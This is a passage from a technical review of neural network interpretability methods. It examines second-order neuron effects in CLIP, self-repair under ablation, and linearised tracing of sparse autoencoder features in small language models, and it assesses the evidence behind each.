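With 5,120 neurons in the layer, that still leaves about ten with scores at least as high, and the researchers knew in advance which one they were looking for. The score also depends on a part of the neuron's output that the rest of the model never receives. Removing a neuron from an MLP changes the centroid by the neuron's read direction, multiplied by the slope of its nonlinearity and by the sum of the entries in its write direction. GPT-2 cancels that sum by subtracting the average of the stream's entries before they reach any later layer. The score's calculation also doesn't involve the word "an". A search for the neurons responsible for that word would need the gradient of its logit.

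## One output direction for each CLIP neuron

A neuron's effect on the logit for one word or class is a single number. CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and texts in one space, outputs a vector. A neuron's effect on that output is also a vector, which researchers can compare with the vector of any word. If the effect points in the same direction for every image, a few words may be enough to describe it. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt tested how far this works for neurons in CLIP's image encoder in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024).

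CLIP also has a text encoder. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on captioned images from the web, so that an image's vector has a high cosine similarity with the vector of its own caption. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. To classify an image, a researcher encodes a phrase such as "A photo of a dog" for each class and picks the class whose phrase vector is most similar to the image's vector. CLIP needs no extra training for this, so the share of correct answers is called its zero-shot accuracy.

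The image encoder in the study is a transformer that cuts the image into patches, represents each patch as a token, and adds an extra class token. After the last layer, a matrix P maps the class token's residual stream into the shared space. The encoder discards the other tokens, so information about a patch can reach the output only if an attention head moves it to the class token.

### What direct effects and ablation miss

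The simplest measure of a neuron's effect is found by applying P to its output without passing it through later layers. For a neuron with write direction w and activation p₀ on the class token, this direct effect is p₀Pw. It doesn't depend on the neuron's activations on the patches.

The direct effects that remain are nearly constant. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, replaced the direct effects of all the MLPs with their averages over ImageNet's validation images. Accuracy fell from 70.2 to 67.0 per cent in the smallest of three models, and by less than 2 points in the other two. The variation in these effects between images therefore has little influence on classification. The last four attention layers supply most of the direct effects that matter, so the MLPs must affect the output mainly by changing the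 inputs to later layers.

Mean-ablating a neuron also captures its effect through those indirect routes, because the later layers are recomputed. But the output can change little even if the neuron was active and its output was useful, because other neurons may carry the same information or later components may compensate for the loss. Such compensation by later components is called self-repair, and the backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example.

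Researchers have measured self-repair mainly in language models. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after an ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. If no later component depended on the ablated one, the two changes would be equal. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

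Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads in several families of language models and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. The repair was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the model predicted the token better without the head. *The Hydra Effect* had found a similar pattern for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would have done, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers.

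Some of this compensation comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, which lowers the scale and amplifies everything that is left. If S is the scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the logit is 10, the ratio is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2 per cent change in scale offsets almost two-fifths of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for around 30 per cent of self-repair.

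The rest may not be a response to damage either. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes that some later units always oppose the earlier one. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the score for the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts 0.6 times the first neuron's contribution. Ablating the first neuron removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.4. The formula counts the other 0.6 as self-repair, although the later neuron follows the same rule as before.

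To test this, Ahmad and colleagues used four language models that classified statements as true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of the classification. They set these neurons to several values between their activation on a statement and their activation on its opposite, and measured the contributions of later units at each value. A true backup unit should stay at its usual level until enough of the signal is gone, while a unit that always opposes the signal should change linearly.

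Of the 81 later units they examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the results at two held-out settings, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This is good evidence for a standing opposition within the normal range of activations. However, the researchers chose units that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so other units may behave differently. They found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they audited, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for individual heads.

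### From the neuron to the output through one head

Gandelsman and colleagues wanted a measure that includes the attention heads but doesn't let later layers recompute. They follow a neuron's output through exactly one later attention head and then to the output of the encoder. They call the result the neuron's second-order effect. (Moeller (2025), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, uses "second-order" differently, for interactions between parts of a caption and parts of an image.)

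Let pᵢ be the neuron's activation on token i, so that it adds pᵢw to that token's residual stream. A later head h moves information from token i to the class token with attention weight aᵢʰ. It also multiplies the vector by its value-output matrix Wₕ, which combines the head's value matrix with the matrix that writes its result back to the stream. The neuron's contribution to the class token along this route is

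pᵢ aᵢʰ Wₕw

Applying P takes it into the shared space, and summing over the tokens and over all the heads in later layers gives the second-order effect:

φ = Σₕ Σᵢ pᵢ aᵢʰ (PWₕw)

The vector in brackets depends only on the model's weights. If we call it vₕ and write sₕ for Σᵢ pᵢaᵢʰ, the formula becomes φ = Σₕ sₕvₕ. Since a head's attention weights add up to 1, sₕ is the neuron's average activation over the image, weighted by how much the head attends to each token.

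For example, suppose a neuron has activation 0 on the class token, 4 on one patch and 2 on another. Two attention heads come after it. The first gives half its attention to the class token and half to the first patch, so s₁ = 2. The second splits its attention equally between the patches, so s₂ = 3. If v₁ = (3, 1) and v₂ = (1, 1), the second-order effect is 2(3, 1) + 3(1, 1) = (9, 5). The neuron's direct effect is zero because it is inactive on the class token.

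The calculation freezes the attention weights at their values for the image, so it doesn't count a neuron's effect on where a head attends. It also freezes the scales of the normalisation steps before each head and before P, and divides the constant offsets from these steps equally among the neurons. It leaves out routes that pass through later MLPs or through two or more heads in succession. Neurons in the last layer have no second-order effect because no attention head follows them.

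### How much the second-order effects matter

The main experiments used ViT-B-32, a 12-layer version of CLIP. Gandelsman and colleagues averaged each neuron's second-order effect over about 5,000 ImageNet training images. They then replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in a layer with these averages, left the rest of the output unchanged, and measured zero-shot accuracy on the ImageNet validation set.

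Layers 8 to 10 mattered most. They come just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects, which is where we would expect to find neurons that work through those attention layers. In ViT-L-14, a larger model, the biggest drop was smaller and the effects were spread across more layers.

For layer 9 of ViT-B-32, the researchers also compared second-order effects with ordinary ablation, whose effects they call indirect.

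| Effect | Accuracy after mean-ablating all neurons in layer 9 | Variance explained by one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |

The study shows the unablated accuracy only as a line on a chart, without a number, so the table doesn't give the exact size of either drop. The two ablations differ by 22.7 points in accuracy, regardless of that baseline.

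Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the gap to self-repair. Ordinary ablation lets the later layers recompute, and their new outputs can compensate for part of the loss. The second-order ablation prevents this by keeping every later activation as it was. However, the researchers did not measure the compensation. If later MLP neurons in CLIP always oppose those in layer 9, as Ahmad and colleagues found for some neurons in language models, a gap could appear without any backup mechanism. The two ablations also differ because only the ordinary one includes the neurons' influence on attention weights.

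The two accuracies therefore measure different things. CLIP actually achieves 52.3 per cent when the neurons in layer 9 stay at their averages. The 29.6 per cent figure measures how much the classification depends on one set of routes while all the others stay intact. Ablating the neurons themselves would not produce that state. In this respect, the measurement resembles edge patching.

Each neuron's second-order effect is significant in fewer than 2 per cent of images. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced each neuron's effect with its average in all images except those where the effect was largest. Accuracy dropped significantly when they replaced it only in the 100 images where it was largest. A neuron may thus be slightly active in most images but matter to the answer in only a few.

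### Why one direction can be enough

The second-order effect is a sum of fixed vectors, one per later head, so its direction can vary between images. In the example above, s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 3 gave (9, 5). An image with s₁ = 4 and s₂ = 6 gives (18, 10), which points the same way, but one with s₁ = 4 and s₂ = 1 gives (13, 5), which points in a different direction. The effect stays close to one line only if the heads' averages stay roughly in proportion, one head dominates, or the fixed vectors are nearly parallel.

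To find the best single direction, Gandelsman and colleagues collected each neuron's largest effects and took their first principal component, r. They then approximated the effect in every image as

φ ≈ xr + b

where b is the neuron's average effect and x is the length of the actual effect's projection onto r. Only x varies between images. The researchers replaced the effects of all the neurons in a layer with these approximations, one layer at a time, and accuracy barely fell.

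This is surprising because in layer 9 a single direction explains only 48.2 per cent of the variance. The layer is important, since replacing its effects with averages lowers accuracy to 29.6 per cent. The variance that the direction doesn't explain must therefore matter much less to the classification than the variance it does.

One likely reason is that the errors of different neurons partly cancel. Suppose 100 neurons each push the output 1 unit towards "dog" and 1 unit in a separate, unrelated direction. The pushes towards "dog" add up to 100 units, but the unrelated pushes add up to only about 10, because the length of a sum of unrelated vectors grows with the square root of their number. Dropping the unrelated pushes would remove half of each neuron's squared length but only about 1 per cent of the total's. Small errors also often leave zero-shot accuracy unchanged, since it changes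 only when a different class scores highest. Gandelsman and colleagues did not test either explanation.

The researchers add the approximations directly to the output, so errors can't grow through later layers as they could in Knittel and Pfister's whole-model test. The accuracy result therefore supports r as a summary of a layer's combined effect on classification, but it's weaker evidence that any particular neuron has only one direction.

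### From a direction to a few words

Because r lies in the space that images share with text, researchers can approximate it with a combination of text vectors:

r ≈ γ₁t₁ + γ₂t₂ + … + γₘtₘ

Gandelsman and colleagues chose the texts by orthogonal matching pursuit. This algorithm first picks the text vector that best matches r, then repeatedly picks the one that best matches the remainder of r, refitting all the coefficients after each pick. It stops after m texts. Coefficients can be negative, which means the neuron pushes the output away from the text.

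The candidate texts were either the most common English words (10,000 or 30,000 of them) or about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the ImageNet classes. With 128 texts per neuron, accuracy came close to the original model's. The descriptions did better than single words when each neuron had few texts, but the difference disappeared as the number of texts grew.

TextSpan, the method they had used for attention heads in 2023, repeatedly picks the description that accounts for the most variation in a head's output across images. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) relates it to PCA over a fixed list of vectors and to the matching pursuit family. TextSpan works on a whole set of output vectors. Orthogonal matching pursuit approximates one vector, so it can be used once each neuron is reduced to a single direction.

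For neuron 2914 in layer 9, the four leading words are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images where its effect is largest contain both cars and boats. Other lists are harder to interpret. Neuron 391 has positive coefficients for "woodworking", "cedar" and "heirloom" and a negative one for "swelling".

Recovering the accuracy with 128 texts doesn't show that the first four describe a neuron correctly. A combination of 128 vectors, chosen from tens of thousands, can approximate many directions that have no simple meaning. The study doesn't repeat the fit with random vectors in place of the texts, so we can't tell how much of the recovery depends on the texts' meaning.

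### Testing the descriptions

The most direct test of a neuron's description would be to use it to predict which images activate the neuron. For selected neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues instead compared the leading texts by eye with the ten images in which the neuron had its largest effect. They report that the texts and images matched, but give no score. For some neurons, the top 50 images also showed concepts missing from the four leading texts.

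A second test used the descriptions to predict CLIP's mistakes. To make images of dogs that CLIP would classify as deer, the researchers found the 100 neurons whose directions best separated the two classes and collected prominent words from those neurons' descriptions. A language model wrote scenes that combined a dog with things from the list, and an image generator drew them. The researchers removed images that contained a deer or lacked a dog.

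About 23% of these images fooled the classifier. The rate was about 6% with words from the indirect effects, about 3% with words chosen only for their similarity to the difference between the classes, and close to zero with random neurons. For the other four pairs of classes, only 5% to 8% of the method's images fooled CLIP. The method had the highest average for all five pairs, but it was clearly ahead of every alternative only for dogs as deer and ships as trucks. For the other three pairs, the results varied too much between the three repeats to show a clear lead.

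This is stronger evidence than the lists of matching images, because the researchers predicted the errors before the images were made. They did not ablate the 100 neurons to see whether the errors disappeared, so other parts of CLIP may have caused some of the errors.

They also used the directions to outline objects in images. For each class, they selected the 200 neurons whose directions best matched the class name, averaged their activations over the patches, and marked the patches above a threshold. On a standard set of outlined ImageNet objects, this labelled 78.1 per cent of pixels correctly, compared with 76.5 per cent for their method based on direct effects. The directions only select the neurons, and the activations determine which patches are marked. The result shows that the directions help to find relevant neurons, but it is little evidence of what those neurons contribute to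 CLIP's output.

### Splitting a neuron by attention head

Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, studied a version of CLIP built on a convolutional network. This network applies a ReLU after each addition to its residual stream, so researchers cannot split the output into contributions from all the earlier layers. They can still isolate the contributions of neurons in the last convolutional block, because a single attention layer turns those neurons' activations into the output. Since no MLPs follow, summing the neurons' contributions over the attention heads captures their whole effect on the output except their influence on the attention weights.

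One direction per neuron was not enough in this model. The researchers reconstructed the output from the leading principal components of each neuron's effect and measured ImageNet accuracy.

| Reconstruction | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| Original output | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |
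| One direction per neuron-head pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |

The last row follows from the formula, although Bu and Gandelsman report it as a finding. A neuron's contribution through one head is sₕvₕ, a number times a fixed vector, so it always lies on one line. The rows for whole neurons are the informative ones because they show that different heads carry a neuron's activation in different directions and in proportions that change from image to image.

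Most of the accuracy depends on a minority of pairs. Keeping the same 20 per cent of pairs for every image, and replacing the others with their averages, lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Keeping only the top 10 per cent of pairs gave accuracy nearly 38 points higher than keeping the top 10 per cent of whole neurons. This comparison favours pairs, however, because the layer has 48 heads, so a tenth of all pairs is enough to keep four or five heads for every neuron. Keeping a tenth of the neurons loses the other nine-tenths completely.

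Some neuron-head pairs seem to represent a narrower concept than the neuron does. Neuron 624 has its largest effects on images of butterflies, while its route through head 21 has its largest effects on images of clothing with butterfly patterns. The text decomposition missed this distinction, giving "butterfly" as the pair's leading word and no words related to clothing. The pair's direction was also much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". Many pairs still respond to several unrelated things.

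An experiment on outlining objects gives another reason to doubt the text matches. The method's score for overlap with the true outlines rose from 20.0 with the 100 pairs that best matched each class name to 26.2 with 20,000 pairs, although most of the added pairs matched the name much less closely. If a close match with a word were a reliable sign of a pair's role, adding so many weaker matches should not have helped this much.

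All of these methods need an output that researchers can compare with text. For vision models without one, *MICLIP* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear map from a layer's activations into CLIP's space. The map is fitted on 100,000 ImageNet images so that its output for each image lies close to CLIP's vectors for that image and for the label the model predicted. Each neuron's direction is then one column of the map. But these columns are filters in Haufe and colleagues' sense, so a neuron that helps the map only by cancelling noise can still have a large column. The fit also doesn't trace a path through the later layers, so it can't show that they use the neuron in the same way. Shi and colleagues test this by suppressing or amplifying the selected units.

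## Tracing sparse features through a linearised MLP

An attention head becomes linear once researchers freeze its attention weights, so they can trace a read direction back through it exactly. But an MLP's nonlinearity acts on the signal itself, so a direction at its output usually has no exact counterpart at its input. This complicates work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers often train on an MLP's neurons or output. To find what drives a feature in one of these SAEs, they first have to trace it back through the MLP.

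In January 2024, Dunefsky and three other researchers tried replacing the MLP with its tangent approximation at one input. They traced five SAE features in GELU-1L and GELU-2L, small language models with one and two layers, trained on web text and Python code. They did not choose the features systematically, but they reported every one they started on, including those where the method did badly.

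### A read direction for a feature spread over many neurons

An SAE is sparse because only a few of its features are active at a time. Each feature can still depend on most of the neurons. GELU-1L has 1,024 MLP neurons, and its SAE rewrites their activations as a combination of 16,384 features. A feature's pre-activation is

h = e₁a₁ + e₂a₂ + … + e₁₀₂₄a₁₀₂₄

where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and eⱼ is the weight the feature gives it. The feature fires when h passes a threshold. If only one weight were large, we could trace that neuron and ignore the others. With hundreds of sizeable weights, we would have to understand hundreds of neurons to understand one feature.

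Each neuron computes aⱼ = g(wⱼ · x + bⱼ), where x is the MLP's input, wⱼ is the neuron's read direction and g is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Differentiating h with respect to x gives

n = Σⱼ eⱼ g′(wⱼ · x + bⱼ) wⱼ

The vector n has 512 entries, the same number as the residual stream, and serves as the feature's read direction at the MLP's input. It is a weighted sum of the neurons' read directions, where each neuron's weight depends on the slope of its nonlinearity at that input. GELU's slope is about 1.08 when a neuron's input is 1, exactly 0.5 at 0, and almost zero at −0.75. A neuron can therefore dominate n on one prompt and contribute almost nothing to it on another.

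The researchers took the gradient n at a prompt where the feature was highly active, then projected three kinds of vector onto it. They first took the dot product of n with all 48,262 token embeddings, which enter the stream at the start. This ranks the vocabulary by how much each token should excite the feature directly, a step the researchers call de-embedding. For an attention head, they computed Vᵀn, where V is the head's matrix, and ranked the tokens by their embeddings' dot products with it. This estimates which tokens would excite the feature if the head attended to them. In the two-layer model, they also projected the write directions of the first layer's SAE features onto n, which gives a connection weight for each earlier feature.

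These projections estimate changes, so they need not add up to the feature's value. For example, a single neuron with no bias and an input of 1 has an output of 0.84, but multiplying the input by the slope gives 1.08.

*Attribution Patching* also assumes that the model is roughly linear near the current input. It uses two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect of every possible patch between two prompts. Here, one gradient similarly scores the whole vocabulary, whereas testing each token by intervention would take tens of thousands of runs.

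The case studies extend a method from *Observable Propagation* (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2024), which targeted differences between logits, such as "she" minus "he", in the 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo. Dunefsky and Cohan pulled this difference back through individual heads and found that the length of the resulting vector was a fair guide to a head's importance. Three of the four heads with the longest vectors also had the three largest effects under path patching. The fourth had little effect, perhaps because of where it attends, which the method leaves out by freezing the attention weights.

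Dunefsky and Cohan also saw a risk in taking the tangent at an extreme input, where the MLP's response may have levelled off and the gradient may be small or misleading. For a logit difference, they could search between a prompt with a male name and one with a female name for the point where the MLP contributes nothing to the difference, and take the tangent there. An SAE feature has no natural opposite to supply a second prompt, and the case studies used highly active examples.

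### Tokens missing from the top examples

Researchers usually interpret an SAE feature by reading the passages where it is most active. For one GELU-1L feature, those passages suggest that it responds to the token `('`, which opens a quoted string in code. The projection also ranked `('` highest, but its other high-scoring tokens included ह, a Hindi character that didn't appear in the top passages.

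To check for a mistake in the method, the researchers ran the model on a prompt containing the Hindi character ह. The feature responded to it, though less strongly than to `('`. They recorded the score before the SAE applied its bias and ReLU, so we can't tell from the score alone whether it cleared the threshold. Similar embeddings alone don't explain the response, because other tokens are closer to `('` than ह is and don't trigger the feature. Hindi characters are probably rare in the text the researchers searched, which would explain why the top passages never included one.

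"Illustration" ranked first among tokens that should excite the same feature through attention head 3, but the token seemed to have no effect when the researchers put it in prompts. Even a correct ranking shows only how a token would affect the feature if the head attended to it. For example, the token `'` scored high in head 0's ranking, but the head attended little to it and contributed mostly through `':` and `('`.

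A second feature responds to "is" in phrases like "It is", especially after punctuation, and promotes words such as "advised" and "recommended". Head 0's highest-ranked tokens were variants of "it", as expected. Head 1's top twenty tokens all looked unrelated, including the word fragments "stitial" and "undes". The researchers tested some of these unrelated tokens by placing them before "it is".

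| Word or mark before "it is" | Feature's activation |
|---|---|
| "then" | 1.390 |
| "stitial" | 1.521 |
| "undes" | 1.626 |
| A comma | 1.733 |

Both odd fragments activate the feature more strongly than "then" does, so the ranking may reflect a real effect. However, "then" is the only ordinary word in the comparison, and a random fragment might have activated the feature just as strongly. The ranking also missed the more useful pattern, which involves punctuation. Adding a full stop before "It is" raised the activation from 1.820 to 1.903, but no punctuation mark came near the top of head 1's list, and the full stop ranked 9,097th.

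The clearest mechanism appeared in a feature that fires on "is" in passages about theology and politics. In the direct projection, "is" and other forms of "to be" ranked highest. Through head 4, the top tokens included "mythology", "soul", "existential" and "Divine". On individual passages, that head contributed through tokens such as "spirit" and "Plato". This suggests that the current token's embedding identifies the word and the attention head adds the topic. The researchers did not test the two parts separately, for instance by changing the topic words while leaving "is" in place.

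### Attention that the projection left out

A third GELU-1L feature fires on `'t`, the end of words such as "doesn't" and "won't", and more weakly on misspellings such as "didnt". The projection ranked `'t` first and also gave high scores to the misspellings and "not". Attention seemed to matter little. On one example, its contributions from all tokens except the prompt's opening marker totalled only 0.34.

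The researchers then replaced the attention layer's output with its output from a prompt where the feature did not fire, which changed the feature's activation by 1.1226. They concluded that attention was doing something useful and that the linear approximation had been misleading.

A tangent can miss an effect like this. Suppose one of the neurons behind the feature has an input of −0.75, where GELU is almost flat. The gradient then assigns almost no attribution to anything that feeds this neuron. If attention supplies −1.75 of that input, removing attention raises the input to 1 and the neuron's output from −0.17 to 0.84. The output changes by about 1, but the tangent predicts almost no change.

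But the two results measure different things. The 0.34 is what attention added on one prompt, excluding the opening marker and the layer's constant bias. Resample ablation replaces one attention output, a, with another, a′, so the linear prediction of its effect is n · (a − a′). If a contributes 0.34 and a′ would contribute −0.78, the predicted change is 1.12 without any nonlinear effect. The case study doesn't report the projection of a′, so curvature in the MLP may explain all or only some of the discrepancy.

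Gradient estimates in general are known to miss effects. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways in which attribution patching produces significant false negatives. False negatives are harder to deal with than false leads like "Illustration". A researcher who uses the projection to choose which units to test will discover the false leads during testing, but will never test the units it wrongly scored near zero.

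### More paths and less readable tokens in two layers

The fifth feature belongs to the second MLP in GELU-2L. It fires on the quotation mark that opens a value in a Python dictionary, such as the one before John in `{'name': 'John'}`. A token can influence the feature directly or through an attention head, the first MLP, or several of these components in turn. Tracing a path through both MLPs requires a tangent approximation for each, and the errors can compound.

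The path through first-layer attention was fairly easy to interpret. Head 2 attends to the preceding token and contributes strongly when that token is `':`. The ranking for this head again mixed plausible and implausible tokens. `:"` and `:'` came fourth and fifth, behind three strings that looked like noise. The original token, `':`, gives an activation of 4.535. When the researchers replaced it with two of these strings in turn, one produced no activation and the other produced 1.038.

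On the direct path, the top ten tokens were uninterpretable, and the quotation mark itself ranked 159th. This might have been specific to the prompt used to compute the gradient, so the researchers averaged the gradients from the 100 most active examples. The top tokens were still uninterpretable, although the quotation mark rose to 87th. The two lists shared 119 of their top 200 tokens.

The researchers checked some of the odd tokens by path patching, changing only the embedding that the second MLP received directly. Replacing the quotation mark with "corro" raised the activation by 0.1079, so the unlikely prediction was correct, though the effect was small. They also moved the embedding gradually from the quotation mark to "VERY". The activation rose at first, as the gradient predicted, then levelled off and fell. The linear approximation therefore held for a small step but not for the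 full replacement. Such small steps never occur in the model's normal use, because no token has an embedding halfway between the quotation mark and "VERY".

The researchers had hoped to express the feature through a handful of first-layer SAE features. Instead, 512 of the 16,384 had connection weights more than two standard deviations from the mean. They took this as evidence that the connections are dense, but the count is hard to interpret alone. If the weights were normally distributed, about 745 would lie that far out in either direction, or about 370 on one side. To judge density, we would need to know how much of the total weight the largest few connections account for. Connection weights also don't show which features are active. Most SAE features are inactive on any given token, so far fewer than 512 may contribute to the feature on a particular prompt.

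The strongest connection came from a first-layer feature that fires on nearly the same quotation marks as the later feature. The two often differed in strength, with one high where the other was low, so the later feature was not a simple copy. The researchers then trained transcoders, which don't require a new tangent for each input.

### Where the tangent is accurate

If an MLP were linear, the gradient would be the same at every input. The researchers tested this for the dictionary feature by comparing the gradients, in pairs, at 48 examples spread across its range of scores. The average cosine similarity was 0.7037 among the 24 most active examples, 0.3089 among the 24 least active and 0.1097 between the two groups. Similarity rose abruptly at about the point where the feature began to fire.

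These figures support using one average direction for strongly active inputs. If the gradients had equal length, a typical gradient's cosine similarity with its own group's average would be about 0.84 in the active group and below 0.6 in the inactive group. The active group's average would approximate the inactive group's gradients very poorly.

For the `'t` feature, the researchers took the gradient at a highly active example and added it to the MLP's input at the last word of each of five prompts that began "The quick brown fox". They also separately measured how closely the gradient at each of these words matched the gradient at the end of "The quick brown fox doesn't", both with the normalisation scale frozen and with normalisation included in the derivative.

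| Last word | Score before | Score after | Increase | Cosine similarity, frozen | Cosine similarity, differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| testing | −1.45 | 1.44 | 2.89 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| test | −0.95 | 2.46 | 3.41 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| eat | −0.64 | 3.72 | 4.36 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| will | 1.11 | 6.16 | 5.05 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| dont | 2.52 | 8.63 | 6.11 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

Adding the vector raised the score every time. In a linear MLP, the increase would have been the same for all five words, but it was more than twice as large for "dont" as for "testing". The direction is therefore useful even where the feature starts out inactive, but the linear approximation does not reliably predict how much the score will rise. The experiment did not include a random vector of the same length for comparison.

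Dunefsky and Cohan also found that a linear prediction got the size of an effect wrong in GPT-Neo. They compared the logits of three stereotypically female occupations with those of three stereotypically male ones, after prompts such as "My friend [name] is an excellent". The difference averaged −2.95 for male names and 5.01 for female names. They traced it to a direction at the name's position in layer 6, then shifted each male name along that direction until its projection matched a female name's. If the model were linear and used only this direction, the shift would have closed the gap of 7.96, but it moved the average by only 2.40. Doubling the shift moved the average by 7.83, more than three times as far, so the response was nonlinear.

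The researchers also tested whether connection weights predict the effects of earlier features. They added the write directions of the first layer's SAE features, one at a time, to the second MLP's input and measured the change in the dictionary feature. The connection weights predicted these changes well on a prompt where the dictionary feature was highly active, but not at all on one where it was inactive.

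Finally, the researchers compared the projections with zero ablation of the token embedding and of the attention output. They did this for each of the five features, first on its 200 most active examples and then on 200 spread evenly across its active range.

| Feature | Agreement with zero ablation | Better treatment of normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| `('` | Strong on both samples | Little difference |
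| "it is" | Strong if differentiated | Differentiating (freezing failed completely) |
| `'t` | Good if differentiated | Differentiating, especially on the wider sample |
| "is" in theology and politics | Weaker but decent | Freezing, on the wider sample |
| Dictionary value | Decent on the most active examples, much worse on the wider sample | Freezing, slightly |

Agreement was generally better on the most active examples. For the one feature in a two-layer model, it fell sharply once the sample included weaker activations. This is more worrying than the failures on inactive prompts because the feature was still active in all of these examples.

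### Two ways to handle normalisation

To handle normalisation, a researcher can either freeze the scale that divides the residual stream or include the division in the derivative. The last column of that table gives no reason to prefer either option.

Let v be the stream and |v| its length, and suppose the feature depends on n · v / |v|. (Models use the root mean square instead of the length, which changes the result only by a constant factor.) With the scale frozen, a part p of the stream contributes n · p / |v|. If we differentiate the division as well, the contribution becomes

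(n · p − (n · v)(v · p) / |v|²) / |v|

The extra term accounts for how p changes the scale. It makes the contributions of all the parts of v add up to exactly zero, because making the whole stream slightly longer doesn't change its direction, and the division removes the change in length.

For example, let n = (1, 0), and let the stream be the sum of a token embedding (3, 0) and an attention output (0, 4). The stream has length 5, so the feature's value is 3/5 = 0.6.

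| Part | Actual loss when removed | Frozen estimate | Differentiated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.384 |
| Attention output | −0.4 | 0 | −0.384 |

The frozen estimate is correct for the embedding but misses the effect of the attention output, which reduces the feature's value only by making the stream longer. The differentiated estimate is nearly correct for the attention output but underestimates the embedding's effect. Neither estimate is better for both parts, so the mixed results across the five features aren't surprising.

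The researchers recommended freezing, mainly because of the gradient comparisons. In the steering table, the frozen gradients are much more alike across prompts. They suggest this is because differentiating removes the part of the read direction that lies along the stream. In a small model, one token's representation can make up much of the stream, so if the feature reads that representation, the removed part is large.

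The "it is" feature is hard to reconcile with this advice. When the researchers left out the derivative of the normalisation, the projection ranked "is" first and "are" second, but it failed completely to predict the effects of zero ablation. When they included the derivative, the projection predicted those effects well, but most of its top tokens were hard to interpret. A readable list of tokens is therefore not good evidence that the method has estimated the effects correctly.

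In larger models, the choice has less effect on the direction itself. Dunefsky and Cohan show that for a random read direction in a 2,048-dimensional stream, differentiating through the normalisation should turn it by less than about 2.5 degrees on average. For three directions they traced in GPT-Neo, the actual angles were between 2 and 4 degrees, giving cosine similarities of about 0.998 or higher.

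A small angle doesn't guarantee similar contributions, though. Differentiating removes the component that gives the whole stream its projection, so the differentiated contributions still add up to zero at a similarity of 0.998. The extra term for each part of the stream is proportional to that part's share of the stream. In a deep model the stream has many parts, so each share is usually small. The shares are large in GELU-1L, whose stream before the MLP consists of little more than a token embedding and one attention layer's output. Some researchers avoid the choice by training models without normalisation or by removing it from trained ones.

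### How much of a unit's effect comes from its strongest activations

If the tangent is reliable mainly where a feature is highly active, its usefulness depends on how much of the feature's effect on the model's output occurs there. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this for neurons in ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded how the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each ImageNet validation image. They expressed the two changes as fractions of the model's total accuracy and loss, then averaged them to get the effect on each image. Finally, they ranked the images by the channel's activation and added up the absolute effects.

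| Images with the highest activations | Share of the effect, all layers | Share of the effect, last block |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

The 0.2 per cent of images with the strongest activations, about 100 images, have nearly eight times the average effect, but they account for less than 2 per cent of the total effect. The top tenth accounts for less than a third. The total counts helpful and harmful effects alike, so it includes many small changes that may have no useful role in the classifier.

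A neuron's lower activations can also have a different meaning from its highest ones. Neuron 136 in the last block responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and at lower activations to dogs and similar animals. Descriptions based on the images that activate it most mention only the snow. Oikarinen and Weng tested such descriptions by using them to predict a neuron's activation on new images and running the classifier with the predictions in place of the real values. On a scale where always predicting the average scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1, the best of three existing methods scored 0.02. Oikarinen and Weng's own method, which fits a weighted sum of several concepts to the whole activation range, improved on this with 0.07 but still left most of what these neurons do unexplained.

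Gandelsman and colleagues' results for CLIP seem to suggest the opposite, since accuracy depended mainly on the images where each neuron's effect was largest. However, they ranked images by effect size, while Oikarinen and Weng ranked them by activation. A neuron could have its few decisive effects on images where it is only moderately active. Gandelsman and colleagues also measured only accuracy, which many small changes can leave unaffected.

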